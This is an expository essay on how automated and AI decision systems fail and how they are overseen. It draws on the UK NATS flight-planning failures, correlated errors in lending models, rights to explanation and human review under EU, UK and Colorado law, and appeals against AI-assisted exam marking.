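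People also scored 10% of the essays as a check on the software. If the sample was random, it should have contained about 140 of the faulty scores among 75,000 checks, or fewer than one in 500. A fault that size hardly changes the average agreement between people and software, especially as human markers often differ by a point. Staff would find it only by looking into individual large gaps, such as a zero that a person would score as a six. Texas checks its software with a similar random sample, which would have the same weakness if staff watched only the averages.

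Teachers' reports also miss some errors. Teachers are more likely to question a zero for a good writer than for a weak one, and they have little time to do it. Massachusetts DESE's *2025 Assessment and Accountability Reporting Schedule* (2025) gave districts from 6 to 11 August, during the school holidays, to report discrepancies in the student-level results.

### The UK flight-planning failure of August 2023

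On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the UK air traffic service NATS lost its automatic processing of flight plans for several hours. The software contained no AI. It takes each flight plan from EUROCONTROL, works out which part of the route crosses UK airspace, and passes the details to controllers.

The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the UK regulator, appointed an independent panel to investigate. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris:

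1. The software found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace and began to look for the point where it would leave.
2. It rejected the first two candidates because EUROCONTROL had added them and they were not in the airline's original plan.
3. The third candidate was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan also contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
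4. The software accepted DVL as the exit point, so the aircraft seemed to leave UK airspace before entering it.
5. It treated the data as corrupt and disconnected itself from the controllers' systems, as its designers had intended.

The backup then took over, received the same plan, ran the same software and disconnected itself too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds. The two systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, which protect against broken equipment but not against an error in software they share.

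This was a failure of verification. NATS had identified the problem of duplicate codes in its design document, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, left the necessary logic out of the program, and neither company's tests revealed the gap. Both companies said they could not reasonably have foreseen the exact combination of circumstances, and the software had processed more than 15 million plans without that combination arising. By the 3 ÷ n rule for failure-free tests, that record rules out only failure rates above one in 5 million plans. NATS handles about 2.5 million flights a year, so the record was still compatible with such a failure every two years.

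The fallback was to type in flight plans by hand. Staff could enter about 60 an hour, while the software handled 800 in a busy hour. Controllers still had four hours of stored data, but it became less accurate as flights changed speed or route. NATS therefore limited traffic to 360 flights an hour from 11:00, and to 30 by 13:00. Nobody reported a safety occurrence as a direct result, which the panel called a significant achievement.

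Recovery was slow because the faulty plan stayed at the front of a queue. Each time engineers reconnected the system, it received the same plan and shut down again. The engineer who could do a full restart was on call at home and took an hour and a half to arrive. NATS asked the manufacturer for help only after about four hours, and the manufacturer estimates that it had a solution within 30 minutes.

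The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers. The panel estimated the cost to airlines at about £65 million and the total cost at £75 million to £100 million. NATS faced a penalty of about £1.8 million for missing its targets that year. NATS told the panel that it would need about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year, to process 80% of the usual volume by hand. The extra staff might pay for themselves if they prevented one such failure every seven to nine years. But NATS also argued that so much typing would introduce more errors into the controllers' data, and the panel agreed that the expansion was not justified.

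The panel made 34 recommendations. It asked NATS to review its fallback arrangements, its software assurance and its policy on running different software in backup systems, and to match the number of engineers on site to the amount of traffic. It also recommended earlier warnings to airlines, joint rehearsals, and stronger financial incentives for NATS to keep the service running. A second, separately written program would be expensive, and Knight and Leveson's findings suggest it might share some of the first program's errors. Withholding from the backup any message that had just shut down the primary would have been simpler and could have prevented the double shutdown. The supplier agreed in hindsight, but it had designed the system to keep every message because later messages can amend earlier ones.

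### A second failure in 2026

In June 2026, the CAA's *Addendum* (2026) confirmed that the organisations concerned had completed all the recommendations or made them part of their normal practice. On 8 September, NATS had another major failure, this time in an older system that holds live flight data. In its preliminary report, NATS (2026) attributes the failure to a previously unknown software defect and several simultaneous events, and says it was unrelated to the 2023 failure. The London centre's system disconnected from the corrupted data, as designed. Controllers handed flights over to neighbouring centres manually, and more than 2,000 flights were delayed, diverted or cancelled.

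The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the NATS air traffic control failure cost the UK economy £33 million (Muncaster, 2026, *NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m*). The CAA has ordered another independent review and expects the final report by 8 March 2027 (CAPA, *UK NATS publishes report on Prestwick centre technical issue in Sep-2026*).

Fixing the causes of one failure does little about undiscovered defects, so the capacity of the fallback still matters. Air traffic services can reduce the number of aircraft they handle. A bank whose fraud model stops can't ask its analysts to check a million payments. It has to decide in advance whether to release them all, hold them all, or apply a few fixed rules, such as a limit on the amount. An exam board can postpone results, at the risk of delaying university places.

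Both NATS systems also stopped because they detected data that could not be right. A learned model given faulty input will usually produce a plausible score instead, so nobody will start the fallback unless a runtime monitor or a person detects the problem.

### Suppliers and the terms they set

NATS depended on the manufacturer's engineers because they understood how the two connected systems worked together. Banks and schools often know even less about the software they buy, because suppliers may withhold its code and data. The National Law Review warns that suppliers may also replace underlying models or deploy agents without changing the contract.

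A deployer can detect some of these changes by regularly running the system on a fixed set of cases. If a lender sends the same 500 stored applications through a scorecard every night, any changed score means someone has altered the model or its inputs. A language model that marks essays may give the same essay different marks on different runs, so a school would have to compare average marks over repeated runs. The deployer still has to test whether a detected change is an improvement.

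Even an upgrade that has worked many times can fail. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the FAA's telecommunications network, traced the US ground stop of 13 November 2026 to two incompatible types of router, according to WPXI's *Routers' 'incompatibility' was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (1 December 2026). It found that a recent upgrade of a line from copper to fibre had made the problem worse. The resulting flood of messages disrupted radio and radar at 17 of the 22 control centers. Another 68 devices of the same model were already in service, and L3Harris did not explain why this one caused so much trouble. Transportation Secretary Duffy told Congress that the company had been too slow to find and isolate the fault, according to Hindustan Times' *FAA contractor blames routers' 'incompatibility' for nationwide ground stop*.

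A contract can require the supplier to announce significant changes, report incidents, allow audits and help with investigations. It also determines who pays for losses. The commentary in American Banker says supplier contracts cap liability at 12 months of fees, though it gives no source. Under such a cap, a bank that pays £200,000 a year for an agent could recover no more than that from the supplier if the agent wrongly released £3 million. The commentary also says US insurers can now exclude generative AI from standard liability policies. A large bank may be able to negotiate better contract terms, but a school or small lender will usually have to accept the standard ones. The deployer stays responsible in any case. The panel on the 2023 failure held NATS ultimately accountable for quality control, although the supplier had left out the code.

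Financial regulators have started to supervise the largest suppliers directly. DORA requires banks to keep a register of their technology contracts. These contracts must include rights to information and, for important functions, audit rights and exit plans. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisory authorities designated 19 suppliers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The authorities can inspect these companies, make recommendations and fine them for not cooperating. The UK has had similar powers since January 2025, but they apply only to companies that the Treasury designates. A year later, the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any.

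Both regimes are meant mainly to prevent an outage at one supplier from disrupting many banks. They are not designed to check whether a credit model rejects the right applicants, and a small company that sells such models would probably not count as critical.

### When every lender uses the same model

Two lenders that buy the same model have a problem like that of NATS's two computers, because an application that one gets wrong, the other will get wrong too. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of the applicants who would repay, and 10,000 such people apply to all three:

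| | Independent errors | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals in total | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| People refused by all three lenders | 80 | 2,000 |
| People who can get a loan somewhere | 9,920 | 8,000 |

Each lender's own error rate is the same in both columns, so no lender would notice the difference in its own tests.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls this outcome homogenization. It is measured by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if errors were independent, here 20% ÷ 0.8% = 25. In their experiments, models that shared training data failed the same individuals more often. Results were mixed for shared foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks, and depended on how the models were adapted. In 2023 Toups, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues examined commercial services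 for recognising images, speech and text. The services all failed on the same cases more often than chance would predict, and improvements to one service seldom fixed those cases.

Newer language models also tend to make the same errors as one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options, models picking wrong answers at random would agree about 33% of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A bank that buys from a second supplier may therefore get less independence than it expects.

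None of these studies measured real loan refusals. Some overlap is unavoidable because some cases are hard for every model. Lenders with separate models may still use the same credit bureau file, so one false entry can count against an applicant with all of them.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate than each user's own judgement. In an invented example, two banks can each finance one more business. A coin toss decides which bank chooses first from three applicants, one of which is clearly the best. A loan officer ranks the best business first 50% of the time, and otherwise second or third with equal probability. An algorithm ranks it first 60% of the time.

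If both banks use the algorithm, the second bank takes the next name on the same list. The best business gets a loan if it is in the top two, which happens 60% + 20% = 80% of the time. If each bank relies on its own officer, the first finds the best business 50% of the time. When she misses it, the second officer makes a fresh ranking of her own and picks it from the remaining two 62.5% of the time:

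50% + 50% × 62.5% ≈ 81%

Before the coin toss, either bank can improve its chance of financing the best business by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does. But that business is slightly less likely to get a loan once both have switched. The effect depends on scarcity, so it fits hiring better than consumer lending, where a bank can usually lend to everyone who passes its cut-off.

Sharing a model can also help some applicants. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which many applicants and institutions choose each other. When institutions share an algorithm, they tend to select applicants they value less, but more applicants get their first choice. People who send many applications also gain less of an advantage, because the same algorithm judges each one and another application no longer adds another chance of a lucky error.

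*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) goes further, casting doubt on the claim that shared algorithms raise the risk of systematic exclusion at all. Whether they do depends partly on what the shared model replaces. If lenders' errors were independent, a shared model would exclude fewer people than the three lenders in the table only if it wrongly refused fewer than 0.8% of reliable applicants. But if all three lenders wrongly refuse the same 10% of reliable applicants because their loan officers distrust the same people, a shared model that wrongly refused 5% would halve the number excluded.

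Lenders may not have much choice, because few organisations can afford to build their own systems (*Algorithmic Pluralism*, 2023). Regulators could find out more than any single lender. DORA's registers already show them which banks depend on the same supplier. To learn whether those banks refuse the same people, regulators would need application records from many lenders, matched by person, and later evidence of who repaid a loan elsewhere.

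## Notice, appeal and legal responsibility

By matching records from many lenders, a regulator could discover that they all refuse the same people. That would not get any of those people a loan. An applicant who thinks a refusal was wrong has to find out that a system was involved, obtain the data it used, correct any error, and reach someone who can change the result. If that fails, she can complain to an outside body. Any of these steps can fail:

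| Step | Refused loan | Closed account | Exam mark in England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn that a system was used | The letter may give reasons without mentioning a model | The bank may not be free to reveal an alert | The results slip shows only a grade |
| Obtain the data | She can see her credit file, but seldom how the score works | Any suspicion report stays secret | She can see marks and comments |
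| Correct an error | The credit bureau corrects its file, but the lender may not reopen the case | She can't dispute data she can't see | Data protection law covers only a wrongly recorded mark |
| Reach someone with authority | Front-line staff often can't approve a loan | Staff who know the reason may not discuss it | Her school has to ask for a review |
| Complain outside | An ombudsman, regulator or court | The same, but she may not see the bank's evidence | A further appeal, mostly about procedure |

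### Finding out and correcting the data

US lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit, but Regulation B does not require them to disclose that a model was involved. If a lender relied on a credit report, another federal law requires it to name the credit bureau, and the applicant can get a free copy of her file. If she disputes an entry, the bureau usually has 30 days to investigate. Correcting an error, such as a payment wrongly recorded as missed, does not reopen her application. She has to apply again, and if the loan was for a house, the house may have been sold by then.

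In the EU and the UK, people can ask any organisation for the personal data it holds about them, and the organisation normally has a month to reply. According to *Exam results*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, students can obtain their marks, the examiner's comments and the minutes of appeal panels. This right doesn't cover copies of their own answers, although schools can order marked scripts from the exam boards. Data protection law requires a board to record a mark accurately but gives no right to challenge the examiner's decision. A student could use it to correct a 47 that a clerk had typed as 41, but not to argue that an examiner who gave 41 should have given 47.

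Customers whose accounts are closed usually have the least information with which to contest the decision. UK rules that took effect in April 2026 generally require a bank to give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation when it ends a payment account contract made since then. The rules make exceptions for suspected crime and for information that the bank may not legally disclose, so they help customers least when a money-laundering alert led to the closure. Customers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman can check the bank's reasons using evidence given in confidence, but customers can't correct mistakes in evidence they haven't seen.

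### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, state their case and contest the decision.

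Credit scoring exposed a gap in this rule. A German lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau. When she asked how SCHUFA had reached the score, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that only the lender had made a decision. The lender could not have explained the score either, because it did not know how SCHUFA calculated it.

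In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. If only the lender's final step had counted as a decision, the applicant would have had no one to ask for an explanation. The Court set no percentage for how heavily a lender must rely on a score. The ruling probably covers a bank whose staff approve every recommendation within seconds, but it might not cover one that checks bank statements and often departs from the score.

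### Rights to a human reviewer

Much of this argument does not arise under the EU's new consumer credit directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026. It covers any assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness that involves automated processing, even if a loan officer made the final decision. The applicant can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, state her case to a person, and request a review of the assessment and the decision, but she has no right to a loan. A lender that refuses her must tell her that it used automated processing and how to contest the result. The directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but excludes mortgages.

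The UK, by contrast, has loosened its rules. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has let organisations make significant automated decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, such as a legitimate business interest. The old limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health information. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them state their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

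These safeguards apply only if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in the decision. A lender therefore has a reason to call its process human-assisted, and an applicant may need to find out what the loan officer did before she knows whether she has any rights. The laws differ most in what triggers them:

| Law | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A significant decision based solely on automated processing |
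| UK rules | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement |
| EU consumer credit directive | A credit assessment that involves automated processing |
| Colorado's law | An adverse outcome that a system's output "materially influences" |

Suppose a loan officer reads an applicant's score, spends 20 minutes reviewing her bank statements, and refuses the loan. The applicant would have a right to a review under the directive and probably under Colorado's law, but probably not under Article 22 or the UK rules.

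### Colorado's amended law

In 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI, but it replaced the law before it took effect. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists the requirements the state dropped, including reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, annual impact assessments, and reports to the attorney general. Those requirements would have made deployers look for harm themselves. The new law relies more on the affected person to notice a problem and ask for a remedy.

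The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas that include lending and education. A deployer must give notice before it uses a covered system, although a prominent public posting is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the deployer must give the affected person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role, and explain their rights. They can then ask how to correct inaccurate data, and can request human review "to the extent commercially reasonable".

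Under the statute, the reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that people at a hearing on the detailed rules disagreed about whether to judge a review by its independence or by whether it changes the outcome. Independence is the better test, because an independent reviewer will confirm many correct refusals.

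The final text of Colorado's amended AI law requires a process for requesting the types, categories and sources of the data that AI used to deny a loan, along with instructions for requesting and correcting the data itself. News coverage made the law sound broader. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reported that banks would have to show customers all the data used. The right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant can have a false missed payment removed, but she can't demand a different score because she thinks hers is too harsh.

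The law doesn't cover fraud prevention and anti-money-laundering controls, so it will do little for most people who lose an account after an alert. A lender doesn't need to send a second letter if its federal refusal notice also meets the state's requirements. Schools can use their existing student-record procedures if these offer a reasonable way to request a correction and, where applicable, reconsideration.

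Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he considers a cure possible. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the fiscal year in which the law takes effect, assuming it would need 0.4 of an extra full-time employee. A borrower who is refused a loan can't sue under the new law, but she keeps her rights under older laws, such as those against discrimination.

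Colorado's detailed rules, adopted in November 2026, set out when a company may decline a request for human review and also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. Enforcement may be delayed because Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged the law in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that the attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on a motion that xAI may file. California's rules, which start on the same day as Colorado's law, give people a right to opt out of some automated decisions unless the business offers a human appeal, according to Taft's *Reminder* (2026).

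### What suppliers and deployers owe under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires more of companies before anyone complains. It classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes. In education, the high-risk uses include deciding admissions, marking students' work and detecting cheating during tests. A detector that checks coursework written at home may fall outside the last category.

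| | Supplier | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, check the training data, document the system, design it for human oversight, and assess whether it complies | Appoint trained overseers with authority; for credit scoring and public services, assess the effect on people's rights |
| During use | Monitor performance, correct faults and report serious incidents | Follow the instructions, check the input data it controls, keep logs, and tell people that the system helps to decide about them |

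A bank that builds its own credit model has the duties of both a supplier and a deployer. A school that uses a general chatbot to mark exams might also have both, because a deployer that uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose can legally become its supplier. Few schools could produce the documentation expected of a supplier.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Credit and education systems now have until 2 December 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision, but they will hardly be able to use it before the high-risk category applies. Even then, a lender that uses a logistic scorecard may argue that the scorecard is not AI.

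The EU AI Act exempts systems for detecting financial fraud from the high-risk category for credit, and its list of high-risk uses doesn't include account closures. The need to keep fraud checks secret doesn't justify exempting a bank from duties it could carry out in private, such as testing for bias or appointing competent overseers.

The Act's high-risk list includes safety components for managing road traffic but not air traffic. For aircraft and other aviation products, the Act works through aviation rules such as those EASA has proposed. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) summarises the 2026 amendments, which also changed the aviation safety regulation.

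Separate rules decide who must pay compensation. The EU's revised product liability law covers software in products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for death, injury, property damage and lost data, but not for purely financial losses. A passenger injured by faulty software may have a claim against its manufacturer, but a borrower who paid a higher interest rate because of a faulty score would have to sue under another law. In discrimination claims, Colorado law divides fault between developer and deployer, and voids contract terms that would make one pay for the other's unlawful discrimination.

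### Why passengers depend on regulators

None of the five steps works for a passenger whose flight was rerouted because of a bad forecast. The software made a recommendation about an aircraft, so she has no decision about herself to appeal and no personal data to correct. She may be told that her flight was late because of "air traffic control", but not whether a storm, a staff shortage or a program caused the delay. She might never learn even of a collision risk if the controllers resolved it.

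EU and UK law requires airlines to look after delayed passengers and, for many long delays, to pay them fixed compensation. However, problems in air traffic control usually count as extraordinary circumstances, which excuse the airline from paying compensation. In the United States, people harmed by a controller's negligence can sue the federal government, but the law protects many policy choices from such lawsuits, and these might include the decision to adopt a tool such as SMART.

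Passengers therefore rely on regulators to approve systems, investigators to examine near misses, and politicians to ask for test results. This oversight can protect them better than individual rights would, because radar records and incident reports reveal dangers that no passenger could see. But when a regulator both runs a system and keeps its test results private, as the FAA has done with SMART, the public has few other ways to judge whether the system is safe.

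Courts can still assign blame after an accident. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four managers at the air traffic company Skyguide of negligent homicide over the Überlingen collision. The court looked beyond the controller who gave the wrong instruction to the managers who had arranged his working conditions.

### Houston's secret teacher scores

Schools also use software to judge their staff. Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that compares students' test scores with those predicted from their earlier scores. In 2012 the district set a goal of removing 85% of the teachers whom the program rated ineffective. SAS kept its algorithm secret, and the district admitted that teachers could not reproduce their own scores with the information they had.

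Teachers could not easily get mistakes corrected either. The program calculates scores for many teachers together, and the district told teachers that reanalysing one teacher's results could change everyone else's. The district therefore had a reason to leave a known error uncorrected.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' main constitutional claim go to trial. Before a public employer dismisses teachers with a legal interest in keeping their jobs, it must give them due process, which includes a fair chance to challenge the evidence. The judge thought a jury could find that secret scores denied them this chance. He wrote that if secret algorithms were incompatible with due process, the remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone, and he did not order SAS to publish its program.

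He also rejected other claims, including one that the scores were too irrational a basis for dismissing teachers. The case never reached trial because the district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. The ruling is therefore useful to public employees but does not ban opaque models in general. It would not help someone refused by a private bank, since the constitutional duty applies only to public bodies.

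### AI marking and academic judgment

University students in England and Wales can take unresolved complaints to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), but a 2004 law bars it from considering matters of academic judgment. The OIA can examine whether a university followed its rules, but it can't decide that an essay deserved 68 instead of 58.

Jim Dickinson's Wonkhe article *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) argues that universities may lose this protection if they let AI mark students' work. The OIA defines academic judgment as a judgment on a matter where "the opinion of an academic expert is essential". If software chose the mark and a lecturer only signed it off, a student could argue that no expert had formed an opinion. The OIA can consider that complaint, because who or what decided a mark is a question of fact.

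Universities usually say that an academic checks every AI mark. In response, Dickinson cites an experiment in which 1,339 teachers in Greece saw a piece of work with a deliberately wrong mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from AI. When the mark was too harsh, the teachers who thought it came from AI ended up 22% further from the right mark than those who thought it came from a colleague. When it was too generous, the label made no difference. This is evidence that checking a mark can be a weaker safeguard than marking the work afresh, but the experiment tested schoolteachers, so it doesn't show how university markers behave.

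The OIA has already dealt with a related complaint, in which a business student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied it, and the OIA found it reasonable to trust the marker's account over an AI-text detector. The dispute was about whether AI had been used at all, so the case does not settle what happens when a university admits that AI proposed the mark.

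Dickinson is probably right about a mark that nobody has properly reviewed. His argument is much weaker where a lecturer marks the essay first and then uses AI to look for mistakes, because she has plainly exercised her own judgment. In cases between these two, the university would need records of what the lecturer read and why she kept or changed the mark. If the mark lost its protection, the student would still not be entitled to a higher one. Another academic would probably mark the essay again, and the new mark would have the usual protection.

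### The errors that appeals leave uncounted

Appeals against school exam grades can correct individual results, and they also produce statistics. In recent summers, schools in England have challenged roughly 5% of GCSE, AS and A-level grades, and exam boards have changed about a fifth of those, or around 1% of all grades. People do most of this marking, so the figures show how well the appeals system works rather than how accurate AI is.

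Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) explains that boards accept requests for these reviews only from schools and colleges, not from students. A school or college can ask for a check for administrative errors, a review of the marking, or a review of how the board adjusted the school's own marks. Reviewers correct marking errors but should not change a reasonable mark, even if they would have given a different one.

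Neither the 20% nor the 1% measures how many grades are wrong. Schools tend to challenge results that look surprisingly low or fall just below a grade boundary, so errors in those results are more likely to be found and to matter. They have no reason to challenge a grade that is too high. Reviews cost money unless the grade changes, and a mark can go down, which discourages some challenges. A student whose teachers expected her to do badly may not get a review, even if her grade is too low.

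Suppose boards award 1,000,000 grades, schools challenge 50,000, and reviews find 10,000 errors. The true total is:

wrong grades = 10,000 + 950,000 × (error rate among unchallenged grades)

The review statistics would be the same whether that error rate is 0.2% or 2%. At 0.2%, there are 11,900 wrong grades in total. At 2%, there are 29,000, and the appeals system has missed almost two-thirds of them.

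A board could tell the two cases apart by having experts re-mark the scripts for a random sample of 2,000 unchallenged grades without seeing the first marks. The experts should find about 4 errors in the first case and about 40 in the second. For essays, the board would have to decide beforehand how large a difference counts as an error, because good markers can disagree.

A lender could sample its refusals in the same way. An officer who has not seen the scores could compare 500 randomly chosen refused applications with the applicants' bank statements and look for mistakes, such as a transfer counted as a missed payment. She would not know which applicants would have repaid, but she could find errors affecting people who never complained.
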